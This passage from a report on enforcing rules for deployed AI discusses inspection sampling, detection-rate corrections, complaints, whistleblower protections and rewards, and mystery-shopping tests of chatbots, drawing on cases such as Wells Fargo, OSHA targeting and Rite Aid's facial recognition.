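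If the IRS had selected claimants to find the most underreported tax of any kind, it would have audited Black claimants at a lower rate than other claimants and found more unpaid tax. But its main programme for these claimants looked for overclaimed credits, which often depend on whether a taxpayer was entitled to claim a child. The largest amounts of unpaid tax came from people with hidden business income, who were disproportionately not Black. Auditing business income costs more per case, which may be part of the reason the IRS focused on credits.

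So the disparity came in large part from what the IRS had decided to look for, although Elzayn and colleagues found signs that the prediction model also contributed. The choice of what to look for is a different problem from the loop in the lender example, but a financial regulator could make a mistake similar to the IRS's. It might train a score to predict missing paperwork, because inspectors find that quickly, and then spend its year inspecting small, disorganised lenders while a large lender with perfect files refuses people automatically.

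Past outcomes can also be a poor record of who broke the rules. The IRS conducts about 70 percent of its audits by mail and generally disallows a claim if the taxpayer does not reply in time. A model trained on those outcomes would therefore partly predict who fails to reply in time.

### Risk scores based on what firms report

Under a programme that ran from 1999 to 2014, OSHA built its inspection lists from employers' own reports, which it collected in an annual survey of 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries. It put the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. Most local offices could not inspect every workplace on a list, so they entered the number they could manage and software drew that many at random.

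The draw created an experiment at almost no cost. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) compared workplaces that the software had picked with others on the same lists. It estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction, and that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many with the same number of inspections if it had chosen the workplaces where a visit would reduce injuries most. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. OSHA had instead relied on past injury rates, but a workplace that was dangerous two years ago may since have replaced its machines.

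The 9 percent figure is less certain than it looks. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by the foundation that paid for the research, reports that the analysis the researchers had specified in advance found a reduction of 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection, which narrowly missed statistical significance. That analysis did not adjust for the 24 percent of workplaces that weren't picked but that OSHA inspected anyway within the next three years, which would make inspections look less effective than they were. The case for better targeting doesn't depend on the exact figure, but the promised doubling might start from a small effect.

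A regulator of AI should worry more that OSHA's injury rates came from employers' own reports. An employer could stay off the list by leaving out injuries, while one that reported honestly could land on it. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* objects that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully and misses firms whose rates are low because their reports are inaccurate. A regulator that ranked lenders by how much automation they admitted to would have the same problem. The 100 offenders in the example all say that staff make the decisions, so they would rank near the bottom.

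OSHA took some precautions against this. As Johnson and colleagues describe in their appendix, each year it added some workplaces to the list because they had not answered the survey or had reported very low injury rates. It also checked a random sample of survey answers against the injury logs that employers had to keep, and fined employers heavily for false answers. It found little misreporting, although the checks could not detect injuries that employees never mentioned to their employer. A financial regulator could likewise reserve some inspections for large lenders that report implausibly little use of AI.

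### Catching and measuring with the same inspections

A regulator can combine a risk score with random sampling. It can use the score to divide the list into groups, then choose whom to inspect at random within each group, taking a larger share from the risky group. Statisticians call this a *stratified* sample.

Suppose a score marks 200 of the lenders as high-risk, and 30 percent of these offend, compared with 5 percent of the other 800. That makes 60 offenders in the high-risk group and 40 outside it. The regulator inspects 60 high-risk lenders and finds 18 offenders, then inspects 40 others and finds 2. It has caught 20 offenders in 100 inspections, twice as many as a simple random sample would catch.

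The raw 20 percent is too high, because high-risk lenders make up 60 percent of the sample but only 20 percent of the industry. To correct it, the regulator multiplies each group's rate by that group's share of all lenders and adds the results:

p = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ = (0.2 × 0.30) + (0.8 × 0.05) = 0.10

W is a group's share of the list, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the rates found in each group. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of W²p(1 − p)/n across the groups. Here it is again about 6 points, so the regulator has caught twice as many offenders without losing precision.

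It can't push this much further, as the table shows for different ways of dividing 100 inspections between the groups (invented figures, rounded).

| High-risk lenders inspected | Other lenders inspected | Offenders found on average | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 40 | 60 | 15 | 5.2 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 5.9 |
| 90 | 10 | 27–28 | 11 |
| 100 | 0 | 30 | no estimate |

If the regulator does all 100 inspections in the high-risk group, it catches the most offenders but learns nothing about the other 800 lenders, which include 40 more offenders. It also can't tell if its risk score has stopped working.

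Even with the 60–40 split, the estimate depends heavily on a few cases. Each offender found among the 40 lower-risk lenders represents 20 lenders in the industry. If the regulator had by chance found four such offenders instead of two, the estimate would have been 14 percent, and if it had found none, the estimate would have been 6 percent.

### Correcting for what inspectors miss

So far the inspectors have recognised every offender they visited. In practice a lender may have a convincing policy and a tidy file, and the inspector may leave satisfied. The *detection rate* is the share of real violations that a method finds when applied to a violator. If inspections catch 60 percent of offenders, a random sample of lenders in which 10 percent offend will show only 6 percent. To recover the true rate, the regulator divides the observed rate by the detection rate:

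true rate = observed rate / detection rate, or P(O) = P(O and caught) / P(caught | O) = 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10

The formula is accurate only if inspectors never wrongly flag an honest lender. If they flag 1 percent of honest lenders, the regulator has to subtract 1 percentage point from both the observed rate and the detection rate, which lowers the estimate to about 8.5 percent.

The detection rate is hard to estimate because nobody has a list of the violations that inspectors missed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates it for fraud at large US companies, using the aftermath of Enron's collapse. Enron, an energy company, collapsed in an accounting scandal in late 2001, and so did its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed companies. All of them had to find a new auditor, while journalists and investors were looking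 for similar fraud among them.

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies. They counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. These frauds had started before the scandal, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the scrutiny exposed all of it at the former Andersen clients, the normal detection rate is the rate of exposed fraud at the other companies divided by the rate at the former Andersen clients.

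The published figures imply that auditors exposed fraud at 7 of the 353 and 14 of the 2,404, or 1.98 and 0.58 percent. Dividing the smaller rate by the larger gives a detection rate of 0.29. Such small counts would be weak evidence alone, but the 168 accounting restatements gave a similar rate of 0.34. Dyck and colleagues combined the two and estimated a rate of 0.33, with a 95 percent range of 0.24 to 0.45. In an average year, 3.39 percent of large companies were committing alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that by 0.33 suggests that about 10 percent were committing such fraud, whether or not it was detected, with a range of 7 to 14 percent.

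Andersen's clients seem to have been no more prone to fraud than other companies. They looked no worse on eight measures of fraud in 1998–2000, and the gap in exposed fraud largely disappeared in 2004–2006, after the special scrutiny had faded. If the scrutiny missed some fraud at Andersen's clients, the true detection rate is lower than 0.33 and fraud is more common, which is why Dyck and colleagues call their 10 percent a lower bound.

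I think the step from 3.39 to 10 percent is a little less secure than it sounds, because it applies a detection rate for accounting problems to all securities fraud, including matters such as concealed price-fixing. The measured rate for securities fraud itself was 0.47, which would give about 7 percent. The paper argues that 0.47 must be too high because new auditors would rarely notice price-fixing. The cases are also alleged frauds that companies settled, and no court established intent.

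An AI regulator would rarely have a case like Enron to learn from, but it could test its own inspectors. In the lender example, it could take the original files of the 20 offenders it already knows of from complaints, give them to inspectors who don't know the outcome, and count how many they identify. If they identify 12, the detection rate is 60 percent. With only 20 files, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent, so an observed offending rate of 6 percent could mean a true rate anywhere from 7.5 to 15 percent. Offenders that attract complaints may also be more careless and so easier to catch, in which case the test would overstate the detection rate.

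The correction is especially important when inspectors find nothing. Suppose that a random 100 lenders produce no offenders at all. If the true rate were p, the chance of missing every offender would be (1 − p) multiplied by itself 100 times. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 percent. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate still compatible with zero findings is 3 divided by the number inspected:

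upper limit ≈ 3 / n = 3 / 100 = 3 percent

The regulator can say that probably no more than 30 of the 1,000 lenders, or 3 percent, offend. If its inspections catch only 60 percent of offenders, it has to divide that limit by 0.6, which raises it to 5 percent, or 50 lenders.

### When many deployers share a provider

Fraud at one company is usually unrelated to fraud at another. But AI deployers often rent the same system, so a fault in it can put every deployer that uses it in violation at once.

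Suppose that 20 providers each supply 50 of the 1,000 lenders, and that the 100 offenders are the customers of two providers whose products automatically refuse applicants unless someone changes a setting. A random sample of 100 lenders still works as before, because each lender had the same chance of selection. But a regulator might prefer to pick 10 providers at random and inspect 10 customers of each, since its staff would have to learn only 10 systems. It would then have about a 24 percent chance of picking neither faulty provider. If that happened, it would find no offenders in its 100 inspections and announce that at most 3 percent of lenders offend.

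Its mistake would be to treat the inspections as 100 separate pieces of evidence. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of inspections by one plus a penalty for similarity:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of customers inspected per provider, and ρ (rho) measures how alike those customers are, from 0 (no more alike than any two lenders) to 1 (identical). If each provider's customers all behave identically, the effective sample is 100 / (1 + 9) = 10, and the rule of thumb gives an upper limit of about 30 percent instead of 3 percent.

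How alike a provider's customers are depends on the violation. A default setting or a biased model will affect most of them. Whether staff read files before confirming refusals depends on each lender's managers, so two customers of the same provider may differ completely. If ρ were 0.3, the 100 inspections would give about as much information as 27 independent ones.

Clustering makes offenders easier to catch. Once the regulator finds one lender with the faulty default, it can ask the provider to name its other 49 customers and check them next. It should leave these follow-up visits out of its estimate, because it chose these lenders on suspicion, as it did the ones that customers complained about.

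If a large AI provider collapsed and its former customers came under unusual scrutiny, researchers could repeat the Andersen study, but the comparison would be harder to trust. Dyck and colleagues could show that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies. A faulty AI system, however, may itself have caused its customers' violations, so researchers who found more violations among them could not tell how much of the difference came from better detection and how much from worse software.

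### When systems change between inspections

Lenders can change their AI systems quickly, so an inspection of the system running on one day can miss offenders. Suppose 100 of 1,000 lenders break a rule against automatic refusals, each for only three months of the year and at different times. On any given day, about 25 of them are breaking it. An inspector who checks only the system running that day will find about 2 or 3 offenders in a random sample of 100 lenders, although 10 percent of lenders offend at some point in the year. Both rates are correct, so the regulator has to say which one it is reporting. To measure the yearly rate, inspectors need records that go back a year.

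Inspection dates also need to be partly random. If the regulator inspects all 100 lenders in March and a provider changes a default setting in April, 50 lenders may start breaking the rules at once, and the March estimate would then be wrong for the rest of the year. Spreading the inspections over randomly chosen dates gives an average that better represents the whole year, but about eight visits a month are far too few to show when the change happened.

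Yearly samples of this size also won't reliably detect moderate changes. If 10 percent of a random 100 lenders offend one year and 15 percent of a fresh 100 offend the next, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points, so the increase could easily be chance. Returning to the same lenders would measure change more precisely, because the regulator would compare each lender with itself. But an inspected lender may behave differently afterwards. The Danish taxpayers whom the authority had audited reported more of their own income the following year than those it had not audited. A regulator that kept returning to the same 100 lenders might therefore see an improvement that had not occurred among the other 900.

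## Using complaints, whistleblowers and press reports

In the invented lending market, complaints led inspectors to offenders far more often than chance would have, and tips from employees and articles in the press can do the same. But these are only leads, and the regulator still has to find out whether the customer, employee or reporter is right.

### What to do with a lead

Suppose a woman complains that a lender refused her application at 11 p.m., two minutes after she submitted it, although its website promises that staff review every refusal. The official who takes the complaint should record the woman's account in her own words, with the date and the lender's reference number, and keep a copy of the refusal letter. The complaint then has to reach the team that supervises the lender. That step can fail, as it did in New York City, where most of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring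 tools never reached the responsible agency.

A single complaint about a refused loan may mean nothing, but an analyst who groups complaints by firm and by practice may find thirty similar ones about the same lender. Grouping complaints by AI provider also helps, in case several lenders share a faulty product.

Next the regulator needs a test that doesn't rely on the lender's word. It could sample refusals from the decision log and check how long staff had each file open before confirming the result. Whatever the test shows, the official should write down what the complaint alleged, how the regulator checked it and why it closed the case, so that the next examiner who receives a similar complaint doesn't have to start from nothing.

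Asking the firm for an explanation is much quicker than testing, and regulators sometimes ask without testing. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, did this at Wells Fargo for about five years.

### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, wanted its branches to sell eight products to every household. To meet their sales targets, some employees forged signatures and opened accounts without the customer's knowledge. Others reported them to EthicsLine, the bank's internal hotline. *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities* (2020), an audit by the Treasury inspector general, who oversees the OCC, cites the bank's own figures for 2009, when 667 reports about employees gaming the sales incentives led to 242 dismissals and resignations.

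That December, an OCC examiner saw the figures for the first three quarters. On 13 January 2010 examiners met senior managers and asked about some 700 such cases, according to the OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017), the agency's investigation of its own conduct. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network, replied that the number was high because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which it then investigated and resolved. She added that the bank capped incentive pay in its branches at 10 to 20 percent of total cash pay. The OCC's reviewers found no evidence that the examiners afterwards asked for a risk analysis or looked for the cause themselves.

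Tolstedt's explanation could have been right, since a bank where staff trust the hotline will receive more reports than one where they are afraid to use it. But widespread misconduct could also produce 700 reports, so the examiners needed evidence to distinguish between the two. They could have picked a few hundred new accounts at random and asked the customers whether they had wanted them. They could also have searched the bank's transaction data, as the bank's own analysts did in the summer of 2013. The analysts found signs that employees were moving customers' money into unauthorised accounts to make it look as if the customers had funded them.

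The examiners mostly reviewed procedures. In July 2010 they read 14 hotline cases of various kinds and judged the bank's handling satisfactory, but the OCC's reviewers later could not find the documentation of that sample. For 2011 they planned a 66-day review of incentive pay, but cut it to a 20-day look at how the bank's auditors covered pay. They also dropped a planned review of the hotline because they had looked at it the year before. In 2013 they meant to test individual complaints, but the bank was slow to supply the case notes and the team was short of staff. In their January 2014 letter about that examination, they reported no features of the incentive programme that would encourage aggressive selling, although the *Los Angeles Times* had by then published two articles about sales pressure and unauthorised accounts.

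Some whistleblowers went directly to the OCC, with no better result. Between March 2012 and September 2016, the agency's complaints unit passed 14 cases about Wells Fargo's sales practices to its large-bank supervisors. OCC reviewers found no documentation for eight of those cases in the supervisors' files. The agency kept whistleblower cases in three separate systems, none of which tracked a case from arrival to resolution.

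The newspaper articles finally exposed the practice. According to American Banker, they prompted an investigation by the Los Angeles city attorney, which the OCC and the CFPB eventually joined. The city sued in May 2015, and the OCC immediately began examining sales practices across the whole bank. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $100 million to the CFPB, $50 million to the city and county, and $35 million to the OCC.

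Even after the articles appeared, the OCC relied on what managers told it. In January 2014 they said the bank had dismissed 30 people. The examiners learned only in May 2015 that the bank's investigation had ended with 230 departures. In 2020 the OCC alleged that this figure was misleading too, because the branch network had been dismissing 1,000 to 2,000 people a year for sales misconduct. The bank admitted that some of its leaders had played down the problem during the 2015 examinations.

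The OCC had leads at Wells Fargo but no check that was independent of the bank's management. Its examiners told Treasury OIG that management's answers had seemed "reasonable and unrehearsed", and that the bank had a solid reputation. Thirty dismissals looked trivial in a workforce of about 200,000. Deposit accounts rarely threaten a bank's solvency, so the examiners treated them as low-risk. They had set their work plan 6 to 18 months ahead, and two other large enforcement orders against the bank were taking up staff. These constraints were real, but the OCC's handbook told examiners to test some transactions periodically even in low-risk areas.

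Since 2017 one OCC office has recorded and tracked every whistleblower case, and large-bank examiners must analyse complaints and whistleblower cases at least once a year. The inspector general confirmed from documents that this process exists, but that does not show whether examiners now test more of the claims they receive.

### Who complains, and who does not

Very few fraud victims complain to a regulator. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) uses surveys the FTC sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. About 45 percent of fraud victims complained to someone other than family and friends. Thirty percent went to the seller or manufacturer and about 12 percent to a bank, card company or other payment service. Fewer than 3 percent went to any government body, and more than half of those chose the local police or a local consumer agency.

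A firm's own complaint file may therefore contain ten times as many cases as the government's file. A regulator that wants leads should ask for the firm's file, although the Wells Fargo case shows that reading it is not enough.

Complaint rates also vary by type of fraud. Around 20 percent of debt-relief fraud victims complained to the government or to a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer disputes. Fewer than 1 percent of people who bought fraudulent weight-loss products did. Some of those buyers may have blamed themselves when the product failed.

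*Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) uses customer lists, which regulators usually lack, from companies that the authorities had taken action against. Raval, an economist at the FTC, matched the victims in nine cases with the complaints about the same companies. One company had more than 12 million victims and drew 4,271 complaints, or 0.35 per thousand victims. Another had 1,801 victims, who had lost about $2,800 each, and drew 259 complaints, or 144 per thousand. A regulator that receives 259 complaints could therefore be dealing with 1,801 victims or, at the first company's rate, about 740,000.

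Complaints also came disproportionately from some neighbourhoods. After adjusting for income, education and other characteristics, Raval estimated that the ratio of complaints to victims was 61 percent lower in an entirely black postcode than in one with no black residents. The difference for Hispanic residents was 43 percent. These figures describe areas, not individuals, and the FTC's surveys found no statistically significant difference overall between racial and ethnic groups.

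The gap persisted in cases where victims had lost thousands of dollars and very likely knew it, though they may not have known where to complain. Distrust of government does not explain the gap well, because complaints to the private Better Business Bureaus showed a similar pattern. Raval suspects a broader alienation from society, but has only limited evidence for it.

Raw complaint numbers can hide under-reporting. In another study, Raval found that heavily black communities file more complaints per head than others, but are also victims far more often. When Raval weighted complaints to correct for who files them, the estimated rate of victimisation in heavily black areas was more than triple the rate in areas with few black residents.

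A better form brings in more complaints but doesn't close the gap in who complains. In October 2020 the FTC cut its online form from seven steps to two and replaced a confusing list of categories. Grosz and Raval (2024) estimate in *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* that completed online complaints rose by 28 percent within a month, entirely because a larger share of site visitors finished the form. If anything, the increase was smaller among black and Latino consumers. The largest increases were in complaints about telemarketing and impostor scams, which reach many people but cost few of them money.

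### Who exposes corporate fraud

Customers often cannot see fraud inside a large company. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds that came to light at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They gathered roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed it. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the executive the press usually calls the whistleblower.

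Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, and the media and regulators of the company's industry exposed 13 percent each. Auditors exposed 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, exposed 7 percent. Giving more weight to frauds with larger settlements raised the media's share to 24 percent, so journalists seem to concentrate on big cases. Some of their stories may have begun with a secret tip from an employee, in which case the employees' share is too low. The sample also excludes frauds that nobody exposed.

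Employees learn about fraud through their work, while outsiders have to search for it. But employees also risk more by reporting it. Of those who came forward by name, 82 percent alleged that the company had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

Financial rewards appear to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Such claims are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Dyck and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for other features of the industries, although healthcare employees may differ in ways the data do not capture. By contrast, they found no sign that the whistleblower protections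 Congress enacted in 2002 had any effect.

### What the SEC's rewards have produced

Congress created a similar reward for securities tips in 2010. If original information leads to a successful action with more than $1 million in sanctions, the SEC must pay the whistleblower between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects. In the fiscal year ending in September 2026, the SEC made 65 awards totaling more than $158 million (Smoak 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*).

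| Fiscal year | Individual awards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 68 | $600 million |
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million |

Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, reports the criticism of Stephen Kohn, who chairs an advocacy group for whistleblowers. Kohn argues that senior executives will risk their careers only for large awards, and that the SEC now pays too little and rejects claims on technicalities. By August 2026, three people had received nearly 90 percent of the fiscal year's award money. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC denied every claim it decided in the first quarter of that fiscal year. By the end of the year, the average award was about $2.4 million, roughly twice the 2025 figure but less than half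 the 2024 one.

The totals depend heavily on a few large cases, and awards cannot be large if sanctions are small. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 and obtained about $1.1 billion, continuing a decline in both. Whistleblowers usually wait years for an award, so the drop in enforcement actions may reduce the number of awards in future years.

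Rewards also attract many useless tips. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, some 12,000 of them from two people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It barred five people that year for repeatedly filing frivolous claims for awards, but its staff still have to sort the tips. On the other hand, one whistleblower explained a web of complicated transactions, identified witnesses and documents, and helped staff draft subpoenas. The report does not estimate how many of the whistleblowers' cases the SEC would have found without them.

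The SEC's whistleblower programme would reward few tips about deployed AI. A false account of an AI system is a matter for the SEC mainly when it misleads investors, and even then the sanctions may be too small to qualify for an award. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers for false claims about their use of AI. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, both far below the $1 million threshold for an award.

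### Who knows what an AI system does

The woman whom the lender refused at 11 p.m. had a clue that the decision may have been automated, but most people can complain only about the result. Regulators should therefore ask complainants what they applied for, when the answer came and what reasons the firm gave, and let an analyst look for patterns across complaints. They should not make complainants say whether AI was involved, because many would answer wrongly or give up.

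Hardly anyone complains about a harm that shows only in comparison with other applicants, so even a good analyst will find little evidence of it in complaints. A low number of complaints about an AI system is therefore even weaker evidence of good behaviour than a low number about, say, double billing.

The clerks who confirm a lending model's refusals know whether they read the files first, and so does the manager who sets their targets. An engineer may know that a model performed badly for some group in testing, and a provider's support staff may know which customers have turned off a safeguard. Because each of them sees only part of the system, the engineer cannot tell a regulator whether clerks read the files, nor can the clerks explain why the model refuses people. Tips are most useful when they are specific enough to check. If a clerk names the queue, the dates and the software screen,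 the regulator can request exactly those log entries before the firm deletes them.

### Protection for staff at deployers

Much of the recent debate about AI whistleblowers has been about companies that build the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of those developers whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law does not cover employees of companies that only deploy AI, such as a clerk at a bank.

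The clerk must rely on older laws, which protect people according to the kind of violation they report. The Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 forbids lenders and their service providers to punish staff who report suspected breaches of consumer finance law, so it probably also covers some engineers at companies that supply credit models. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act protects a recruiter who objects that a screening tool discriminates against women. A general California statute also protects employees of any company who report a suspected violation to a government agency.

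A weakness of these laws is that the employee must reasonably believe the employer is breaking a law, which a clerk may find hard to judge if no law clearly requires a person to read each file. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would fill part of this gap. It would cover violations of federal law in the use of AI as well as its development, and failures to deal with a substantial danger to public health or safety.

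The EU's protection is broader. Its whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 and covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, at deployers as well as providers. They may go straight to a public authority, which normally has three months to tell them what it has done. The European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential online channel in November 2025, but designed it mainly for people who work with providers of AI models. Someone at a bank or a shop would usually have to work out which national authority to report to instead.

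Neither SB 53 nor the directive offers whistleblowers rewards. If the healthcare figures are a guide, protection alone may bring in few tips. A hospital employee could already seek a reward under the False Claims Act if the hospital's software inflates its bills to the government, but a clerk at a private lender usually could not.

### Researchers, journalists and Rite Aid

Outsiders have found several of the best-known faults in deployed AI. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists studies in which academics, journalists and campaigners examined systems for hiring, tenant screening, child welfare and criminal justice, and it credits these studies with prompting lawsuits, congressional hearings and product recalls. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial recognition products regularly for years without measuring whether they worked equally well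 for different groups. It began only after independent researchers had published such a comparison, and then found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

In July 2020 Reuters reported that Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, had also used facial recognition, installing it in about 200 stores over about eight years to alert staff when a suspected shoplifter walked in. The reporters had thousands of pages of internal documents and had interviewed more than 40 people familiar with the systems. They also visited 75 stores in New York and Los Angeles and found the cameras in 33 of them, more often in poorer areas. The visits let them check their leads independently of the company, a step the OCC had not taken at Wells Fargo. Rite Aid told Reuters that it had switched the cameras off.

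The FTC brought its case on 19 December 2023, alleging that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had filled the database with poor-quality photographs and had not trained staff properly. The system produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed customers around the shop, searched them or publicly accused them of theft, and they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more common in mainly black and Asian neighbourhoods. The settlement bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

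Rite Aid disputed the allegations, called the system a pilot in a limited number of stores, and said it had stopped using the technology before the FTC's investigation began. That order of events suggests, but does not prove, that the article prompted the investigation.

Customers had little chance of alerting the FTC themselves. According to the agency, Rite Aid did not tell them about the system and discouraged employees from mentioning it. Some customers whom staff had wrongly confronted did complain, but they complained to Rite Aid, since most complaints go to the company involved.

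The case took more than eleven years. By the FTC's account, Rite Aid began using the system in October 2012, nearly eight years before Reuters exposed it. The settlement came three years and five months after that. The article probably led Rite Aid to stop long before the FTC acted, because the chain was well known and had a reputation to protect. A small deployer that didn't interest reporters could have kept using its system.

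## Testing services undercover

The Reuters reporters who visited 75 Rite Aid stores checked their leads by walking in like any other customer. Regulators take the same approach in mystery shopping. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does so because, according to *SUP 2.4 'Mystery shopping'* in its handbook for firms, it is very difficult to establish afterwards what a firm told a genuine customer. The customer remembers only part of the conversation, and the firm's file contains only what the adviser chose to write down.

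A chatbot conversation usually leaves a transcript, but the firm holds it and may delete it after a few weeks. An undercover tester keeps a separate copy.

### Running an exercise

Suppose a furniture shop tells its regulator that its chatbot informs every customer with a faulty sofa of the legal right to a refund. (The shop and all figures about it are invented.) The regulator first needs a question that testers can answer from recorded conversations, such as "In what share of conversations about a faulty sofa does the chatbot mention the refund?" Testers can measure this share if the regulator decides in advance what counts as a mention. A question like "Does the chatbot treat customers fairly?" is too vague.

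CGAP's *Mystery Shopping*, a guide for financial supervisors, recommends recruiting shoppers whose real circumstances match the customer profile they will present, because they can answer unexpected questions truthfully. Shoppers can act some other traits, such as knowing little about finance, and the guide suggests assigning these traits at random. Otherwise the most confident shoppers might always play the well-informed customer, and nobody could tell whether staff were responding to the shopper's knowledge or confidence.

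The script must not give away the answer. If a tester asks, "Don't I have a right to a refund?", the chatbot will probably agree, but many real customers don't know to ask. The tester should describe the fault, ask what to do, and raise the refund only if the chatbot hasn't. The regulator can then distinguish a chatbot that mentions the refund unprompted from one that mentions it only when asked and one that never does. The regulator can check whether the script sounds natural by running a few trial conversations.

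The regulator then spreads its sample of conversations over different days, devices and ways of describing the fault. Testers save each conversation in full, with the time and the web address, because a summary would again depend on what the tester remembers.

Graders should not know which firm or customer profile a transcript came from. This *blind coding* stops a grader who already distrusts the firm from reading every ambiguous answer as a failure. Two people should grade the same transcripts separately. Two graders who each flag 10 of 100 transcripts can agree on 90 while flagging only 5 of the same ones. If their flags overlap that little, the definition of a failure needs work.

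Finally, the shop sees the findings and can reply before the regulator acts. It might show that the testers used an old page, or it might admit something new. In some countries, CGAP notes, the law allows the regulator to act against a firm only after a formal inspection or customer complaint. Test results can still help such a regulator decide what rules to write.

### When the file and the conversation disagree

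The FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), sent shoppers to six large UK banks and building societies between March and September 2012. The shoppers had £30,000 to £40,000 to invest and wanted it to grow, usually over at least five years. They had no script beyond this and answered questions from their own lives. They recorded every meeting and did not buy anything. A market research company managed them and did not tell them who the client was. No shopper visited the same firm twice.

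The FSA's *Assessing the quality of investment advice in the retail banking sector* (2013) covers 231 undercover visits. The advice was unsuitable in 11 percent of them, and in another 15 percent the adviser had not gathered enough information to ensure it was suitable. One adviser learned that a customer owed about £9,000 on a credit card but recommended investing rather than paying off the debt.

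The recordings also revealed false paperwork. One shopper wanted her money back after three years for a holiday, but the adviser's written report said she wanted to invest for "at least five years". Another adviser explained that the firm's software would probably choose a cautious investment for an inexperienced customer who entered five years, and so typed in twenty instead. The FSA worried that the firms' own monitoring teams would miss bad advice when they reviewed such files. An outside examiner who read only the files could miss it too, as could one who read a decision log, since the log would show the twenty years that the adviser had typed.

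The 11 percent rate of unsuitable advice depends partly on the customers the FSA invented. In about 23 visits, a tenth of the total, the shopper wanted to invest for only three or four years. Most of these visits ended in unsuitable advice, so they account for at least 12 of the roughly 25 unsuitable cases. The rate among the other 208 or so visits was therefore about 6 percent at most. If half the shoppers had wanted to invest for such a short time, the FSA would have reported a much higher rate for the same banks.

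CGAP treats mystery shopping as a qualitative method whose results are not statistically representative, but the FSA was confident that its results represented each firm's wider sales because it had spread the visits across many branches and advisers. That spread makes the results good evidence about customers like the shoppers, but the FSA had excluded people with more than £150,000 in assets or £15,000 in unsecured debt. It also had only about 38 visits per firm. At an 11 percent failure rate, that gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a ranking of the six firms would be unreliable unless the gaps were large.

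The firms agreed to retrain advisers and to look for past customers whom they had advised badly, with an independent third party carrying out or overseeing the work. The FSA began an enforcement investigation into one of the firms but did not name any of them. Your Money's *Banks giving poor advice must be identified, says consumer group* (2013) reports the Financial Services Consumer Panel's complaint that withholding the names kept consumers "in the dark".

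### Documents that customers never received

In 2023 the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, coordinated a similar exercise with five national regulators, some of which only observed. Shoppers contacted 37 financial institutions, 250 times in person and 90 times online, to ask about personal loans or payment accounts. EU law requires a standard document listing an account's fees, so that customers can compare accounts before they sign. The EBA (2023) reports that 63 percent of institutions did not provide it in person and 69 percent did not provide it online.

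These figures probably overstate the number of violations. The shoppers left before signing anything, because signing would have required them to reveal their identities. For loans, the law requires lenders to give customers the standard information "in good time" before they commit, and the EBA accepts that some lenders might have supplied it later. Some of the missing fee documents might also have come later. The sample was also small and covered only a few countries.

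Even so, the shoppers noticed things that a written policy would be unlikely to mention. Some lenders added their fees to the loan amount without asking for explicit consent. Customers got fuller information by phone than by email, and online chat rarely provided any details about a particular product. A regulator that had tested only branches would have missed the problem with online chat, the channel that firms are most likely to hand over to a chatbot.

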